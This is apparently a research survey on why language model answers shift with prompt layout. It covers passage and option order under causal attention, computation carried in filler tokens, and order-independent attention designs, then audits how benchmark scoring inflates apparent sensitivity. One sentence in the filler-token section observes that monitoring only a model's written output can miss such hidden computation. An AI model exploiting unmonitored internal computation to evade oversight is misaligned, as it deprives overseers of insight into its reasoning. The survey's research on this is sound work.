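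This makes unfamiliarity unlikely as the main cause but does not rule it out. Base models may also have learned mostly from texts in which questions follow the passage, and five examples give them little practice with the reverse order. The small model Qwen3-0.6B did gain 11 points from those examples.

Models could still reproduce the options when the passage came after them, so losing the options does not explain the effect of order. When asked, they repeated each option word for word in 94.7% of cases with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

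Comparing architectures is the most informative test. If causal attention causes the gap, models in which prompt tokens can use information from later tokens should not have one. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Can prompt tokens draw on later ones? | Passage first | Passage last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 causal models (average) | No | 69.3 | 54.5 | 14.7 |
| FalconMamba-7B, chat version | No | 74.0 | 55.2 | 18.7 |
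| Flan-T5-XL | Yes | 77.4 | 76.0 | 1.4 |
| Dream 7B, chat version | Yes | 79.6 | 78.1 | 1.5 |
| RoBERTa-Large | Yes | 22.3 | 23.8 | −1.5 |

Flan-T5 processes the prompt with an encoder, in which every token can draw on every other, and writes the answer with a separate causal network. The gap averaged 2.3 points across four sizes of Flan-T5. RoBERTa has only an encoder, and Ok and Lee report an average gap of almost exactly zero for six models of this type. But those models scored between 21% and 24% on questions with four options, which is no better than guessing. A model that guesses will have no gap whatever its architecture, so these six results are not evidence about what causes the gap.

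Dream is better evidence because it scores well and still has almost no gap. It fills in text over several passes and lets tokens draw on later ones within a block. FalconMamba, which has no attention, builds a running summary of the text from left to right, and its gap is larger than the average for causal models. The limit therefore seems to come from processing text strictly from left to right, and causal attention is only the most common way to do that.

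The information argument does not explain why the gap varied with the position of the correct option. The gap was 22.4 points when the correct option was A, 20.5 for B, 19.2 for C and only 9.9 for D. Under that argument, the gap should not vary, because the hidden states of all four options equally lack information about the passage. Being next to the passage may help option D, and the models may also have leaned towards D when the passage came last.

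Ok and Lee also found that their open models did about as well with no passage as with the passage last, and concluded that the models don't use a passage placed last. Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, made some use of it. Without reasoning, it scored 87.4% with the passage first, 75.5% with it last and 66.4% with no passage.

### Changing the computation

Ok and Lee then tried to create the gap in prompts that did not have it. In prompts with the passage first, they blocked only the attention from the options to the passage. Average accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%, a larger drop than the explanation predicts. If the options had only lost their information about the passage, accuracy should have fallen to about 54.5%, the level when the passage comes last.

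The researchers also tried to close the gap with *activation patching*, which copies internal states from one run of a model into another to find out what those states cause. They took the options' hidden states from a run with the passage first and inserted them into the middle and later layers during a run with the passage last. This raised accuracy by 6.0 points. Repeating the options after the passage was simpler and raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

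These averages hide large differences between model families. The table averages the results for the individual models, in percentage points.

| Family | Gap between orders | Change from blocking attention | Change from patching | Change from repeating the options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (6 models) | 13.1 | −12.6 | −1.0 | +7.7 |
| Gemma (4 models) | 14.4 | −11.5 | +7.5 | +11.2 |
| Qwen (11 models) | 15.7 | −40.1 | +9.2 | +7.4 |

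In the Llama and Gemma models, blocking attention lowered accuracy about as much as moving the passage did, as the explanation predicts. The extra drop from blocking came from the Qwen models. Several of them fell to the level of guessing, so the block probably disrupted them in some other way as well. Ok and Lee write that accuracy fell by 25 to 28 points in all three families, but this does not match their results for individual models.

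Patching worked best in the Qwen models, recovering 16.6 of the 18.1 points lost in Qwen3-4B. It lowered accuracy in four of the six Llama models. The inserted states come from a prompt with a different layout, and the mismatch may harm some models more than others. Of these changes, only repeating the options helped all 21 models, but accuracy was still 6.5 points lower than with the passage first.

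Written reasoning should also help, since it can draw on the whole prompt. When the 21 models reasoned first, the gap between the two orders fell from 14.7 points to 7.5, but accuracy with the passage last did not rise. It went from 54.5% to 50.6%, while accuracy with the passage first went from 69.3% to 58.1%. These accuracies are not comparable before and after reasoning, because the researchers also switched from comparing the probabilities of the four letters to extracting an answer from generated text. The result for Gemini 3 Flash is clearer because they scored its generated answers both times. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 87.4% to 92.9% with the passage first and from 75.5% to 90.9% with the passage last, which reduced the gap from 11.8 points to 2.0.

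### Information that is available but unused

The order of passage and question also matters when there are no answer options. Ok and Lee tested ten models on SQuAD 2.0, where the answer is a short phrase from the passage. The average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct phrase, was 61.2 with the passage first, 49.5 with the question first and 17.3 with no passage.

The information argument explains this less well. When the question comes first, the model can already use it while processing the passage, so one might expect the model to benefit, just as a person who knows the question in advance can look for the answer while reading.

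*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar order effect in models that answer questions about images. The model turns the image into hundreds of tokens, and the question can come before or after them. The NaturalBench benchmark groups related questions and counts a group as correct only if every answer in it is right. On this benchmark, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 27.0% with the question first and 35.1% with it last. Three other models also did worse with the question first, while Gemma-3-27B did about equally well either way.

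The researchers found that an early question affects how the model processes the image. In one example, when the model was asked whether an adult was chasing a child before it was given the image, the hidden states for parts of the image moved towards words such as "adult" and "chase". But the position that produces the answer put little of its attention on an early question. The share peaked at 6.8%, compared with 14.8% when the question came last.

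Low attention could be a side effect rather than the cause, so they also blocked particular connections on 250 pairs of questions. When the question came last, blocking attention from the answer position to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points, and blocking attention to the image changed nothing. When the question came first, blocking attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points, but blocking attention to the question had no effect, so the answer position makes no direct use of an early question.

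Repeating the question after the image recovered most of the loss, and controls run by Abhinandan and colleagues ruled out extra image tokens and extra computation as the cause. Repetition can therefore help in two ways. A later copy contains information that the first copy could not, and it is closer to the answer, where the model is more likely to use it. Ok and Lee's repeated options have both advantages, and their experiment does not separate them. Only the first advantage follows from causal attention. Training could in principle remove the second, and the Gemma-3-27B result suggests that it may already have done so in some models.

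### What extra tokens can compute in theory

In theory, the number of layers limits what a network can compute with filler tokens. A network with 60 layers performs at most 60 steps in sequence before it produces a token. Filler tokens let it do more work at each step, but they don't add steps, because information that travels from the question to a filler token and on to the answer must still move up through the same 60 layers. A chain of thought does add steps, because the model feeds each written token back in at the first layer, so 100 tokens of reasoning allow up to 6,000 steps in sequence.

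In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) tested what extra parallel work can achieve. In one task, a model had to decide whether any three codes in a list add up to zero when each digit position is added separately and only the last digit of each sum counts. In the list 01, 10, 73 and 27, the last three codes add up to zero because their first digits sum to 10 and so do their second digits.

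Attention compares tokens in pairs, which makes a search for triples hard to do in a few layers. Filler gives the network room to split the search into two steps:

- Each filler position adds one pair of codes. Four codes form six pairs, and one of them, 73 and 27, gives 90.
- In the next layer, each filler position checks whether some other code completes its pair. The pair that gave 90 needs 10, which is in the list.

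The last token then only has to check whether any position found a match. A four-layer network with 34 million parameters learned to solve the task perfectly with filler and failed without it. It learned this only after training on worked solutions that split the problem into parallel parts. It did not learn to use filler from solutions in which each step depended on the previous one.

Theorists describe the limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. The circuits' gates can take majority votes, and the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Theorists believe that tracking a set of cups through a long series of swaps lies outside this class, because each swap depends on the one before. Pfau and colleagues point out that a long enough chain of thought can take a network beyond TC⁰, but filler cannot.

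They left open whether filler could let a network solve every problem in the class. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that it can, for slightly idealised networks and an amount of filler that grows as a power of the input's length. A network can also add sequential steps without writing anything, by running the same layers repeatedly. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey of such designs, describes filler as extra workspace and repeated layers as extra depth. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) draws the same contrast between filler and chain of thought.

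Merrill and Sabharwal also prove that, with enough filler, a causal network, where no token can draw on later ones, can reproduce the output of a network in which every token draws on every other. The construction adds one block of filler for each layer, each as long as the prompt. In the first layer, the first block draws on the whole prompt. In the second layer, the second block draws on the first, and so on. The last block ends up with the hidden states that the prompt would have had without the causal rule.

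So a network could use filler to work out what "Lyon" means in light of a passage that comes after it. This makes two of the candidate explanations harder to tell apart, because a gain from filler could come from overcoming the limit on information flow and not only from extra arithmetic. However, the construction needs 12,000 filler tokens for a prompt of 200 tokens and a network of 60 layers. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. Repeating the prompt probably makes the task easier than filler does, because each position in the second copy starts with the right word and does not have to retrieve it.

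### Following a calculation through the filler

Brauer and colleagues looked for such computation in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on the fact-recall, spelling and equation problems where filler had raised their accuracy. They found similar gains in Kimi K2.5, which was trained to reason, after suppressing its written reasoning. Its accuracy on small systems of equations rose from 31% to 46% with filler. When instructed to write the filler itself and not to reason in words, Kimi K2.5 did this in 71% of attempts, and 25 counting tokens of its own then raised its accuracy on the equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

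Attention patterns in DeepSeek V3 show that filler tokens carry information from the question to the answer. Without filler, up to 15.8% of the attention from the position that produces the answer goes to the question. With filler, that share falls to between 3% and 4% in the same layer, and 13% to 18% goes to the filler tokens, which attend to the question and to one another.

To find out what the filler positions contain, the researchers used the *logit lens*. It takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and applies the final step that normally turns the last hidden state into word probabilities. This roughly indicates which words that state makes more likely. One type of problem asks for the sum of two atomic numbers, such as those of tungsten (74) and carbon (6). The first number usually appeared at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in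 the last layers, just before the answer.

When the model answered incorrectly, the two numbers were still present but their sum was not, so it had recalled both facts but failed to add them. On the systems of equations, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers with and without filler, but filler spread them over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it. These results fit the theory that filler lets the model do more work in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps.

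A number can be present in a hidden state without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored keys and values at the filler positions from one problem into another. Suppose the first problem asks for Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the second asks for Beethoven's age at death plus 93, which is 149. If the answer depends on these keys and values, copying them from the first problem into the second should move the model's answer towards 128.

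In 500 pairs of this kind, with 100 dots as filler, the first problem's answer rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of candidate answers to the second, and the model gave it as its answer in 13% of cases. On 409 pairs of equation problems, it rose from 236th to 15th, and the model gave it in 6.4% of cases. When the model's answer to an equation problem changed to something else, it usually matched neither problem's correct answer. The filler therefore influences the answer strongly but rarely decides it alone, probably because the rest of the prompt still supports the original answer.

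The choice of positions matters too. In problems that add two recalled facts, the researchers transplanted only the 12 positions where the first number was most visible, and the donor's answer moved up 65 places. It moved up 70 places when they transplanted the whole filler region, and only 12 places when they transplanted the other 41 positions. If filler helped only by making the prompt longer, the choice of positions would not matter.

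They also tried to recover the hidden numbers without knowing them in advance. Their program collected the words that stood out at the filler positions and passed the top 50 to a second language model, which guessed what the first model had been working on. Across the four tasks, its first two guesses included the right value in 82% to 94% of cases. For sums of two facts in DeepSeek V3, keeping only the numbers in the list lowered the success rate from 82% to 36%, because the second model could no longer use names of elements as clues. These rates cover only problems that the first model answered correctly.

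### A gain without access to the question

Baherwani and colleagues obtained less orderly results with another open model, Qwen3-235B. They tried 17 types of filler on four-digit multiplication and varied the number of solved examples in the prompt. With 100 filler tokens and two examples, 16 of the 17 types helped, by an average of 1.6 points. With 20 examples, only nine helped, and the average gain was 0.1 points. If only the extra positions mattered, neither the type of filler nor the number of examples would make much difference.

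Some of the effects have nothing to do with calculation, such as the long outputs that Qwen3.5-397B produced after lists of words. A harmless number sequence caused the same failure once animal names made up a quarter of it, and the model then wrote until the server cut it off. Scores also depended on the setup. Without filler, the same model scored 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves and 99.3% on the same problems through a commercial provider.

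One experiment looked for a mechanism by giving Qwen3-235B short pieces of code and asking how many variables each one sets. Using animal names as filler helped much more than Fibonacci numbers on this task. A simple classifier trained on the hidden states at the filler positions picked the correct answer from five possibilities 70% of the time with animal names and 55% with Fibonacci numbers, compared with 56% with no filler. The filler positions therefore hold information about the answer when filler helps, but the classifier does not show that the model uses it.

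They then copied hidden states from runs with animal names into runs with Fibonacci numbers. Copying at any of the tested layers up to the 30th recovered more than 90% of the difference in accuracy, while copying at layer 70 or later recovered nothing. The researchers conclude that the benefit arises early in the network. But copying states at the very first layer is almost the same as replacing the Fibonacci numbers with animal names, so it was bound to recover most of the difference. The drop after layer 30 is more informative, because it suggests that most of the useful information in the filler has reached later positions before the last layers.

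The result that fits hidden calculation least well comes from multiplication without solved examples. Using counting as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% when the researchers blocked the filler tokens from using anything before them, including the question. In a second set of runs, filler raised accuracy from 41.8% to 47.2% without the block and to 48.8% with it. Filler tokens that have no access to the question cannot help calculate its answer. They may instead work as a cue to answer in a certain way, or change how later tokens distribute their attention.

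These findings are compatible with those of Brauer and colleagues, because the models and tasks differ. Qwen3-235B's average gains on multiplication were three points or less, while filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on systems of equations. The transplants show that filler positions hold intermediate results in a model that gains a lot from filler, but a small gain in another model may have a different cause. A gain from filler therefore doesn't establish hidden calculation without a further test, such as blocking access to the question.

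Training has not made the benefit of filler reliable either. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B by reinforcement learning on prompts with filler. The model developed strong preferences for certain types of filler, but filler gave it no lasting advantage.

Monitoring only a model's written output can miss this kind of computation, although on simple problems researchers can recover much of it from the hidden states.

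### Models that ignore the order of the options

Knowing how token order enters a network's computation makes it possible to remove its influence. A network gets information about order from each token's position number and from the causal rule, which limits the tokens each token can draw on. Removing only the position numbers is not enough. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) cites a proof that a network can reconstruct the whole order from the causal rule alone.

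McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, therefore change both. Their method, Set-Based Prompting, requires no further training. In the chemistry question about mixtures, it would give "air", "salt", "water" and "ammonia" the same starting position and stop them from drawing on one another. Tokens after the options can still draw on all of them. Attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so the model's output is the same for every order of the options. The options must not have letters, because "A" and "B" would bring the order back.

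The effect on accuracy was usually small. The researchers tested models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. Accuracy stayed within the range each model showed when the answer options were reordered, except for Llama 3 8B Instruct on CommonsenseQA. The researchers ran all 24 orders of the options on MMLU. With the method, the Llama 2 models matched or beat their accuracy with a typical order, but Llama 3 only matched its accuracy with its worst order.

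McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest three reasons for the losses: the network does less computation, each option lacks information about the others, and the training data contained no such input. The last is the easiest to fix. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained two Llama 2 models on questions in the new format, with a method that penalises near-ties between the correct option and the best wrong one. Both models then scored higher on CommonsenseQA, which was not part of the training, than the original models did, even when an original model was given credit for every question it got right in at least one of two orders. Ordinary training, which only raises the probability of the correct answer, lowered accuracy.

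Egressy and Stühmer also let each token draw on later parts of the prompt, except where this would connect two options. They retrained five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters separately on each of four benchmarks. The modified models matched or outperformed ordinary versions when the options were in random order. They did much better when the researchers chose the worst order for each question, because the order of the options doesn't affect their answers. A majority vote over all orders also makes the answer independent of order, but it needs 24 runs for four options and 120 for five.

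Even this design needs precise arithmetic. Reordering the options changes the order in which the chip adds numbers, and the resulting rounding differences can alter the output. Such differences also cause many of the changes between identical runs. Egressy and Stühmer had to run their models at higher precision to guarantee identical answers.

McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested the two parts of Set-Based Prompting separately on a subset of MMLU, changing either the position numbers or the attention rule. Changing the attention rule reduced the differences between orders much more than changing the position numbers, although the size of the effect varied between models. This supports the idea that shuffling options changes answers partly because an option's hidden states depend on which options come before it, and not only because of a preference for certain positions.

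### Fragile, or limited in a known way?

The effect of putting the passage last fits a known limitation better than fragility, which would make responses to small disturbances unpredictable. When a system has a known limitation, one can predict when it will do worse and what will help. All 21 of Ok and Lee's causal models lost at least ten points on average when the passage came last, and repeating the options helped all of them. Models that could do the task and let tokens draw on later ones lost very little.

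The causal rule partly explains why shuffling the options changes a model's answers. Under this rule, a new order always changes the hidden states, and removing the rule's effect on the options makes the answers stable. But users can't predict from this which answers will change or whether the new ones will be better. The effect of filler comes closest to fragility, because the same sequence can help one model and ruin another's answers, and adding solved examples can reverse its effect.

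The evidence from inside networks covers only open models, since researchers need access to the hidden states. Ok and Lee intervened only on models with up to 9 billion parameters. Brauer and colleagues studied much larger models, but on problems with a few intermediate values that can be named. For leading closed models, outsiders can test only whether answers change as the theory predicts. Gemini 3 Flash lost accuracy when the passage came last and regained most of it by reasoning. This is consistent with the causal attention explanation, but it could also happen if the model had been trained on few such prompts and needed more time to handle them.

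## Audits of scoring: how much of the change lies in the measurement

Changing a prompt can change the format of a model's answers without changing the answers themselves. If the harness's scoring rules handle one format better than another, the benchmark score changes too, and the difference looks like sensitivity in the model.

### How scoring creates apparent sensitivity

Some harnesses compare the words of a generated answer with those of a reference answer. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, give an example in which the reference is "50 years" and the model replies "Fifty years". One of the two words in the reply also occurs in the reference, and one of the two words in the reference occurs in the reply, so precision and recall are both 1/2. The F1 score combines them:

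F1 = 2 × (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2) = 0.5

The correct answer earns half a mark. If a reworded prompt leads the model to write "50 years" instead, its score doubles even though the answer is the same.

Other harnesses search the reply for a letter and may find the wrong one. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) describe a multiple-choice question about attacks on emergency systems whose answer is B. The model, Primus-Merged, began its reply by copying the options, and the harness took the first letter it found, the A at the top of the copied list. On 950 of the 1,072 questions in this test, the model gave an explanation or a copied list instead of a choice, so its score mostly reflected whether it had followed the format.

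Likelihood scoring avoids these problems because it does not read generated text. The harness computes the probability of each option as a continuation of the prompt and selects the highest. To avoid penalising long options, it can average the log-probabilities of an option's tokens, but this favours common phrases, whose later words are almost certain once the first has appeared. Suppose that option B in the chemistry question about mixtures is "sodium chloride" instead of "salt", and that each word is one token. The model gives "air" a probability of 10% and "sodium" 2%, and after "sodium" it gives "chloride" 98%. The scores are:

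- air: ln 0.10 = −2.30
- sodium chloride: (ln 0.02 + ln 0.98) / 2 = −1.97

The harness selects "sodium chloride", although the model is about five times as likely to write "air".

A scoring fault makes a model look sensitive to prompt changes only if it affects some versions of a prompt more than others. A harness that rejects the same correct answers in every version lowers the model's score but doesn't make it look less stable.

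### The case that sensitivity is an artefact

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity reported in earlier research comes from scoring faults of this kind. They tested seven models, four of them open, on six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. The templates differed in instruction wording, option labels and requested answer format. They scored the replies once with conventional rules and once with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared each reply with the correct answer.

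The contrast is largest for the open model Gemma-2-9B. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of its accuracy across templates was 28 percentage points under the conventional rules and 0.5 points under the judge. The ranking of the four open models was also much more consistent across templates under the judge. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from different templates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column comes from a separate check by human annotators, who marked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

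| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, conventional rules | Ranking agreement, LLM judge | Questions always right or always wrong under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |

With only four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. The average would therefore be 0.92 if 40% of template pairs differed by one such swap and the rest ranked the models identically.

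On MATH, the conventional harness recognises equivalent forms of a mathematical expression, and its rankings were as stable as the judge's. Careful rules can therefore work as well as a judge. For the older model Llama-2-7B, switching from the conventional rules to the judge raised average accuracy from 37% to 56% and reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 2. Most of its instability therefore came from the scoring rather than from a weakness that newer models have overcome.

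On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, however, the conventional rule was likelihood scoring, so the comparison changes both how the researchers obtained the answer and how they marked it. It shows that option probabilities were unstable across templates while generated answers were, on average, stable, but not that a parser misread what the models wrote. One template asks for a reply of the form "I have chosen option [choice]". If the harness compares the options' probabilities immediately after such a prompt, the model is about to write "I", and all the options may be improbable.

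The study also never reordered the options, repeated the prompt or reran it, so it is strong evidence only about rewording and relabelling.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

The human annotations weaken the claim that models are stable. On GPQA Diamond, Gemma-2 was either right with every template or wrong with every template on only 26 of the 50 questions. On the other 24, it was right with at least one template and wrong with at least one other. Scoring faults can't explain this, because people read and judged the answers. Hua and colleagues nevertheless treat the rate of agreement as evidence that templates have little effect.

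The averages can stay stable because gains and losses on individual questions cancel. Suppose that a model's answers to 48% of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, or 95, were coin tosses under every template, and that its other answers never changed. The standard deviation of its accuracy would be:

√(95 × 0.25) / 198 ≈ 0.025

A model that guessed on nearly half the questions would thus have a standard deviation of only 2.5 points.

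The 52% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way and comes from one small model, Gemma-2, on a very hard benchmark, GPQA. Using twelve templates also gave each answer many chances to change. But GPT-4.1 mini's correctness also changed on 16 of 50 MATH problems, even though average scores there were stable under both kinds of scoring. Some of those changes may come from the solved examples in the prompts, which also differed between templates. The annotators recorded only whether an answer was correct, so answers may have changed more often than these figures show.

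### Scoring the same outputs twice

The most direct way to isolate a scoring fault is to store a model's outputs and score them again under a different rule. Because the outputs are identical, any difference in the results must come from the scoring. Berriche and colleagues did this as part of an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models.

One benchmark reports several measures for the same outputs without naming a main one. The model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole output had to match the answer and 80.0% when only its beginning had to match. This gap was extreme, as the median difference among the eight models for which the choice of parser mattered was 1.3 points.

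The treatment of unreadable answers often mattered more. In one test, Gemma-4-31B gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, both correct. The benchmark leaves out unreadable answers, so the model scored 100%. Counting them as wrong would have given it 0.2%. On another task, giving unreadable answers the worst possible mark instead of leaving them out lowered the scores of nine models by a median of 55.9 points. If doubling or reordering a prompt makes more answers unreadable, a harness that leaves them out will score the original and changed prompts on different sets of questions.

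Rescoring cannot help when the output contains no answer. One benchmark's prompt ends by asking for a reply in the format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for a letter. Gemma-4 often repeated "ANSWER: X" verbatim until it reached its token limit. It scored 4.0%, while the median for unaffected models was 91.9%. In another case, a harness limited replies to five tokens, but the provider of GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16 and rejected every request. The harness scored the error messages as answers and gave the model 0.3%, from letters that matched by chance. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%.

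The rejected requests are purely measurement errors. The copied placeholder is harder to classify, because the wording of the prompt did change what the model wrote. The model failed to follow an instruction, but that is not evidence that its underlying answer to the question changed.

Berriche and colleagues also compared likelihood scoring with generated answers on the same questions, and neither method consistently gave the higher score. Gemma-4 scored 86.6% by likelihood and 45.7% by generated answers, while Qwen3.6-35B scored 59.2% and 85.9%. These gaps are unusually large. The median difference was 2.8 points across the eight models for which the researchers report one.

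### Twenty-six configurations of one test

*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) compares the effects of scoring method, option order and prompt format in a single experiment. Twelve open models answered 3,679 four-option questions from ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and TruthfulQA under 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations combined six option orders with four prompt formats, and a parser read the letter or digit the model generated. The other two used likelihood scoring. The reference configuration had lettered options in their original order and a generated answer.

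The table gives the average share of all questions that a model answered correctly in every version when only one choice varied.

| What varied | Number of versions | Correct in every version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference configuration) | 1 | 0.75 |
| Option order | 6 | 0.60 |
| Prompt format | 4 | 0.40 |
| Scoring method | 3 | 0.31 |
| All three | 26 | 0.11 |

About 80% of the answers that were correct at the reference setting stayed correct under every change of order, 53% under every change of format and 42% under the change of scoring method. Nine of the 12 models lost the most correct answers when the scoring method changed. Parupudi points out that scoring had the fewest versions and therefore the fewest chances to change an answer, so the comparison, if anything, understates its effect.

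But the two likelihood configurations change more than the scoring. Their prompts contain the question and the word "Answer:" but not the list of options, and the harness evaluates each option separately as a continuation. If the question is "Which of these is a mixture and not a compound?", nothing in the prompt shows what "these" refers to. Hiding the options removes information, so it is not a redundant change. The figure of 0.31 combines the effects of likelihood scoring and of hiding the options, and the experiment cannot separate them.

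These two configurations also appear to account for the lowest scores in the widest bands. Gemma 4 31B, the top model at the reference setting, scored between 31% and 89% depending on the configuration. With the options in their original order, it answered 41% of questions correctly in all four generated formats, so none of those formats could have produced the 31% score. By the same reasoning, the lowest scores of all five models that varied by more than 40 points must come from likelihood scoring or from a generated format with shuffled options. Likelihood scoring is much more likely to be the source, since Gemma 4 31B fell to ninth and tenth place under it.

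Gemma 4 31B's scores would still vary widely without the likelihood configurations. It scored 88% with lettered options in one of the shuffled orders. With numbered options in the same order, it ranked below the top two models, so it scored at most 52%, the second-placed model's score. Its scores on generated answers therefore varied by at least 36 points, compared with 58 points over the whole grid.

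Scoring faults may also account for part of that remaining drop. The harness allowed eight tokens for a reply and marked it wrong if they contained no valid letter or digit. A model that started with a long introduction could therefore be marked wrong even if it would have gone on to answer correctly. The letter parser can also find an answer where the model gave none. It converts the reply to capitals and looks for a free-standing A, B, C or D, so a reply that starts "This is a mixture" counts as a choice of A. Parupudi recorded the number of unreadable answers but did not separate them from wrong ones in the results.

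Hua and colleagues' results add to the suspicion, because they show that numbering the options need not make a question much harder. Four of their 12 templates use numbered options, yet Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge barely varied across all 12 when a judge read the replies. This does not settle the matter, since Gemma 4 is a different model and some of Parupudi's questions come from other benchmarks.

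Parupudi's main claim is that, on average, 95.7% of the difference in accuracy between neighbouring models on the reference ranking came from questions that at least one of the two answered unstably. On questions that both answered stably, five of the 11 pairs of neighbours had identical results, four differed on one question, and two had differences that cancelled out.

The test for stability is very strict, so this result doesn't prove that the rankings are arbitrary. A question counts as stable for a model only if the model is right in all 26 configurations or wrong in all 26, including the two that hide the options. In the ten pairs with a difference to explain, only 154 questions on average, or 4.2%, were stable for both models. The other 95.8% of questions accounted for 95.7% of the difference, about what an even spread over all questions would produce. Pooling the pairs, so that larger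 differences count for more, raises their share of the difference to 99.7%, only slightly above an even spread.

Changes in the models' ranking are better evidence. Four models came first in at least one configuration, but two of them did so only once, with leads of one question and three questions. Gemma 4 31B beat Llama 3.3 70B by 4.8 points at the reference setting but scored lower in eight of the 26 configurations. Parupudi's lists of winners and runners-up imply that these eight were the six with numbered options and the two with likelihood scoring. Gemma stayed ahead in the other 18, which covered three lettered formats and all six option orders. The instability at the top of this ranking thus comes from the configurations in which the measurement is most doubtful, and reordering the options alone did not put Llama ahead of Gemma.

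### Separators, synonyms and typing errors

A much smaller change can also produce large differences in scores. Many tests put solved examples before the question. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character separating those examples. Across 30 characters, MMLU accuracy varied by 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. On ARC-Challenge, the same models' accuracy varied less, by 1.8 to 10.5 points.

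GPT-4o had the widest range on MMLU, from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign. Of the 30 characters, 27 gave scores between 65% and 79%, so the other three account for most of that range. The researchers scored the open models by likelihood, but OpenAI's interface did not provide the probabilities they needed, so they parsed GPT-4o's written replies instead. Their original parser failed and they wrote another, but they did not check the replies with a judge. The low score with a question mark may therefore reflect replies that the new parser could not read.

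Separators also seem to affect the models themselves. Telling Qwen2.5-7B which character separated the examples raised its average MMLU score from 49.7% to 63.9%. In a list-lookup task, Llama-3.1-8B gave the relevant entry more attention when line breaks separated the examples than when spaces did. A real effect is therefore likely, but these results don't show how much of the 18 to 29 points it explains.

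Changing the words of the question has a smaller effect on average. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite the questions given to 23 models. Replacing words with synonyms lowered average MMLU accuracy by 7.7 points, while changing the grammar, for example from active to passive, lowered it by 1.6. Neither change had much effect on the models' MMLU ranking. On a medical test with free-form answers, which a language model marked out of 50, scores fell by 1.25 points with synonyms and 0.54 with grammar changes.

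The synonyms did not always preserve the meaning. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities". Only the original is the name of his theory, so a model could answer the original question correctly and get the reworded one wrong. Some of the 7.7 points therefore come from changes in meaning rather than sensitivity to wording.

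In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested paraphrases, typing errors and changes in spacing. They asked models to generate the answer letter, which avoids the problems of likelihood scoring. For each type of change, they averaged the losses from the most damaging version on each of six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4 points with paraphrases and 6.5 with typing errors and similar changes to words. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7 and 9.3.

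For Opus 4.5, the small loss from paraphrasing agrees with Hua and colleagues' results. The loss from typing errors is harder to attribute to scoring, because the model had to give a letter in both cases. Choosing the worst version exaggerates the losses, though, and a typing error can make a question harder to read even if it remains answerable.

Romanou and colleagues also estimate that changes in the prompt account for up to half of the variance in whether answers were correct. They describe this as an upper limit because they ran each prompt only once and could not separate the effect of the changes from differences between runs of the same prompt.

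### Which effects survive better scoring

Most of the large changes in average accuracy from rewording the instructions or relabelling the options shrink to a few points or less when the model generates an answer and a method more flexible than fixed pattern matching reads it. Model rankings also become more consistent, but they can still change on hard questions. On GPQA Diamond, agreement between templates on the ranking of the four open models reached only 0.50.

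The effect of option order remains after accounting for scoring. The model has to produce the same kind of reply in every order, so there is no obvious reason for a parser to work with one order and fail with another. Parupudi converted each chosen letter back to the option it stood for before marking it, and a fifth of the answers that were correct at the reference setting still became wrong in at least one of the other five orders. Hanna and Feng also compared the content of the choices, and the flip rates they found over rotations support the same conclusion.

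Likelihood scoring alone cannot explain the effect of placing a reading passage after the options, because Ok and Lee also found a gap in Gemini 3 Flash's generated answers. They used letter probabilities to score their open models, but their prompts included the options, which makes the method less distorting than Parupudi's likelihood configurations.

Some gains from repeating a prompt are equally hard to attribute to scoring. In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, the Claude models had to answer immediately with a number, no matter how many times the prompt repeated the problem. This left little room for parsing to differ between versions.

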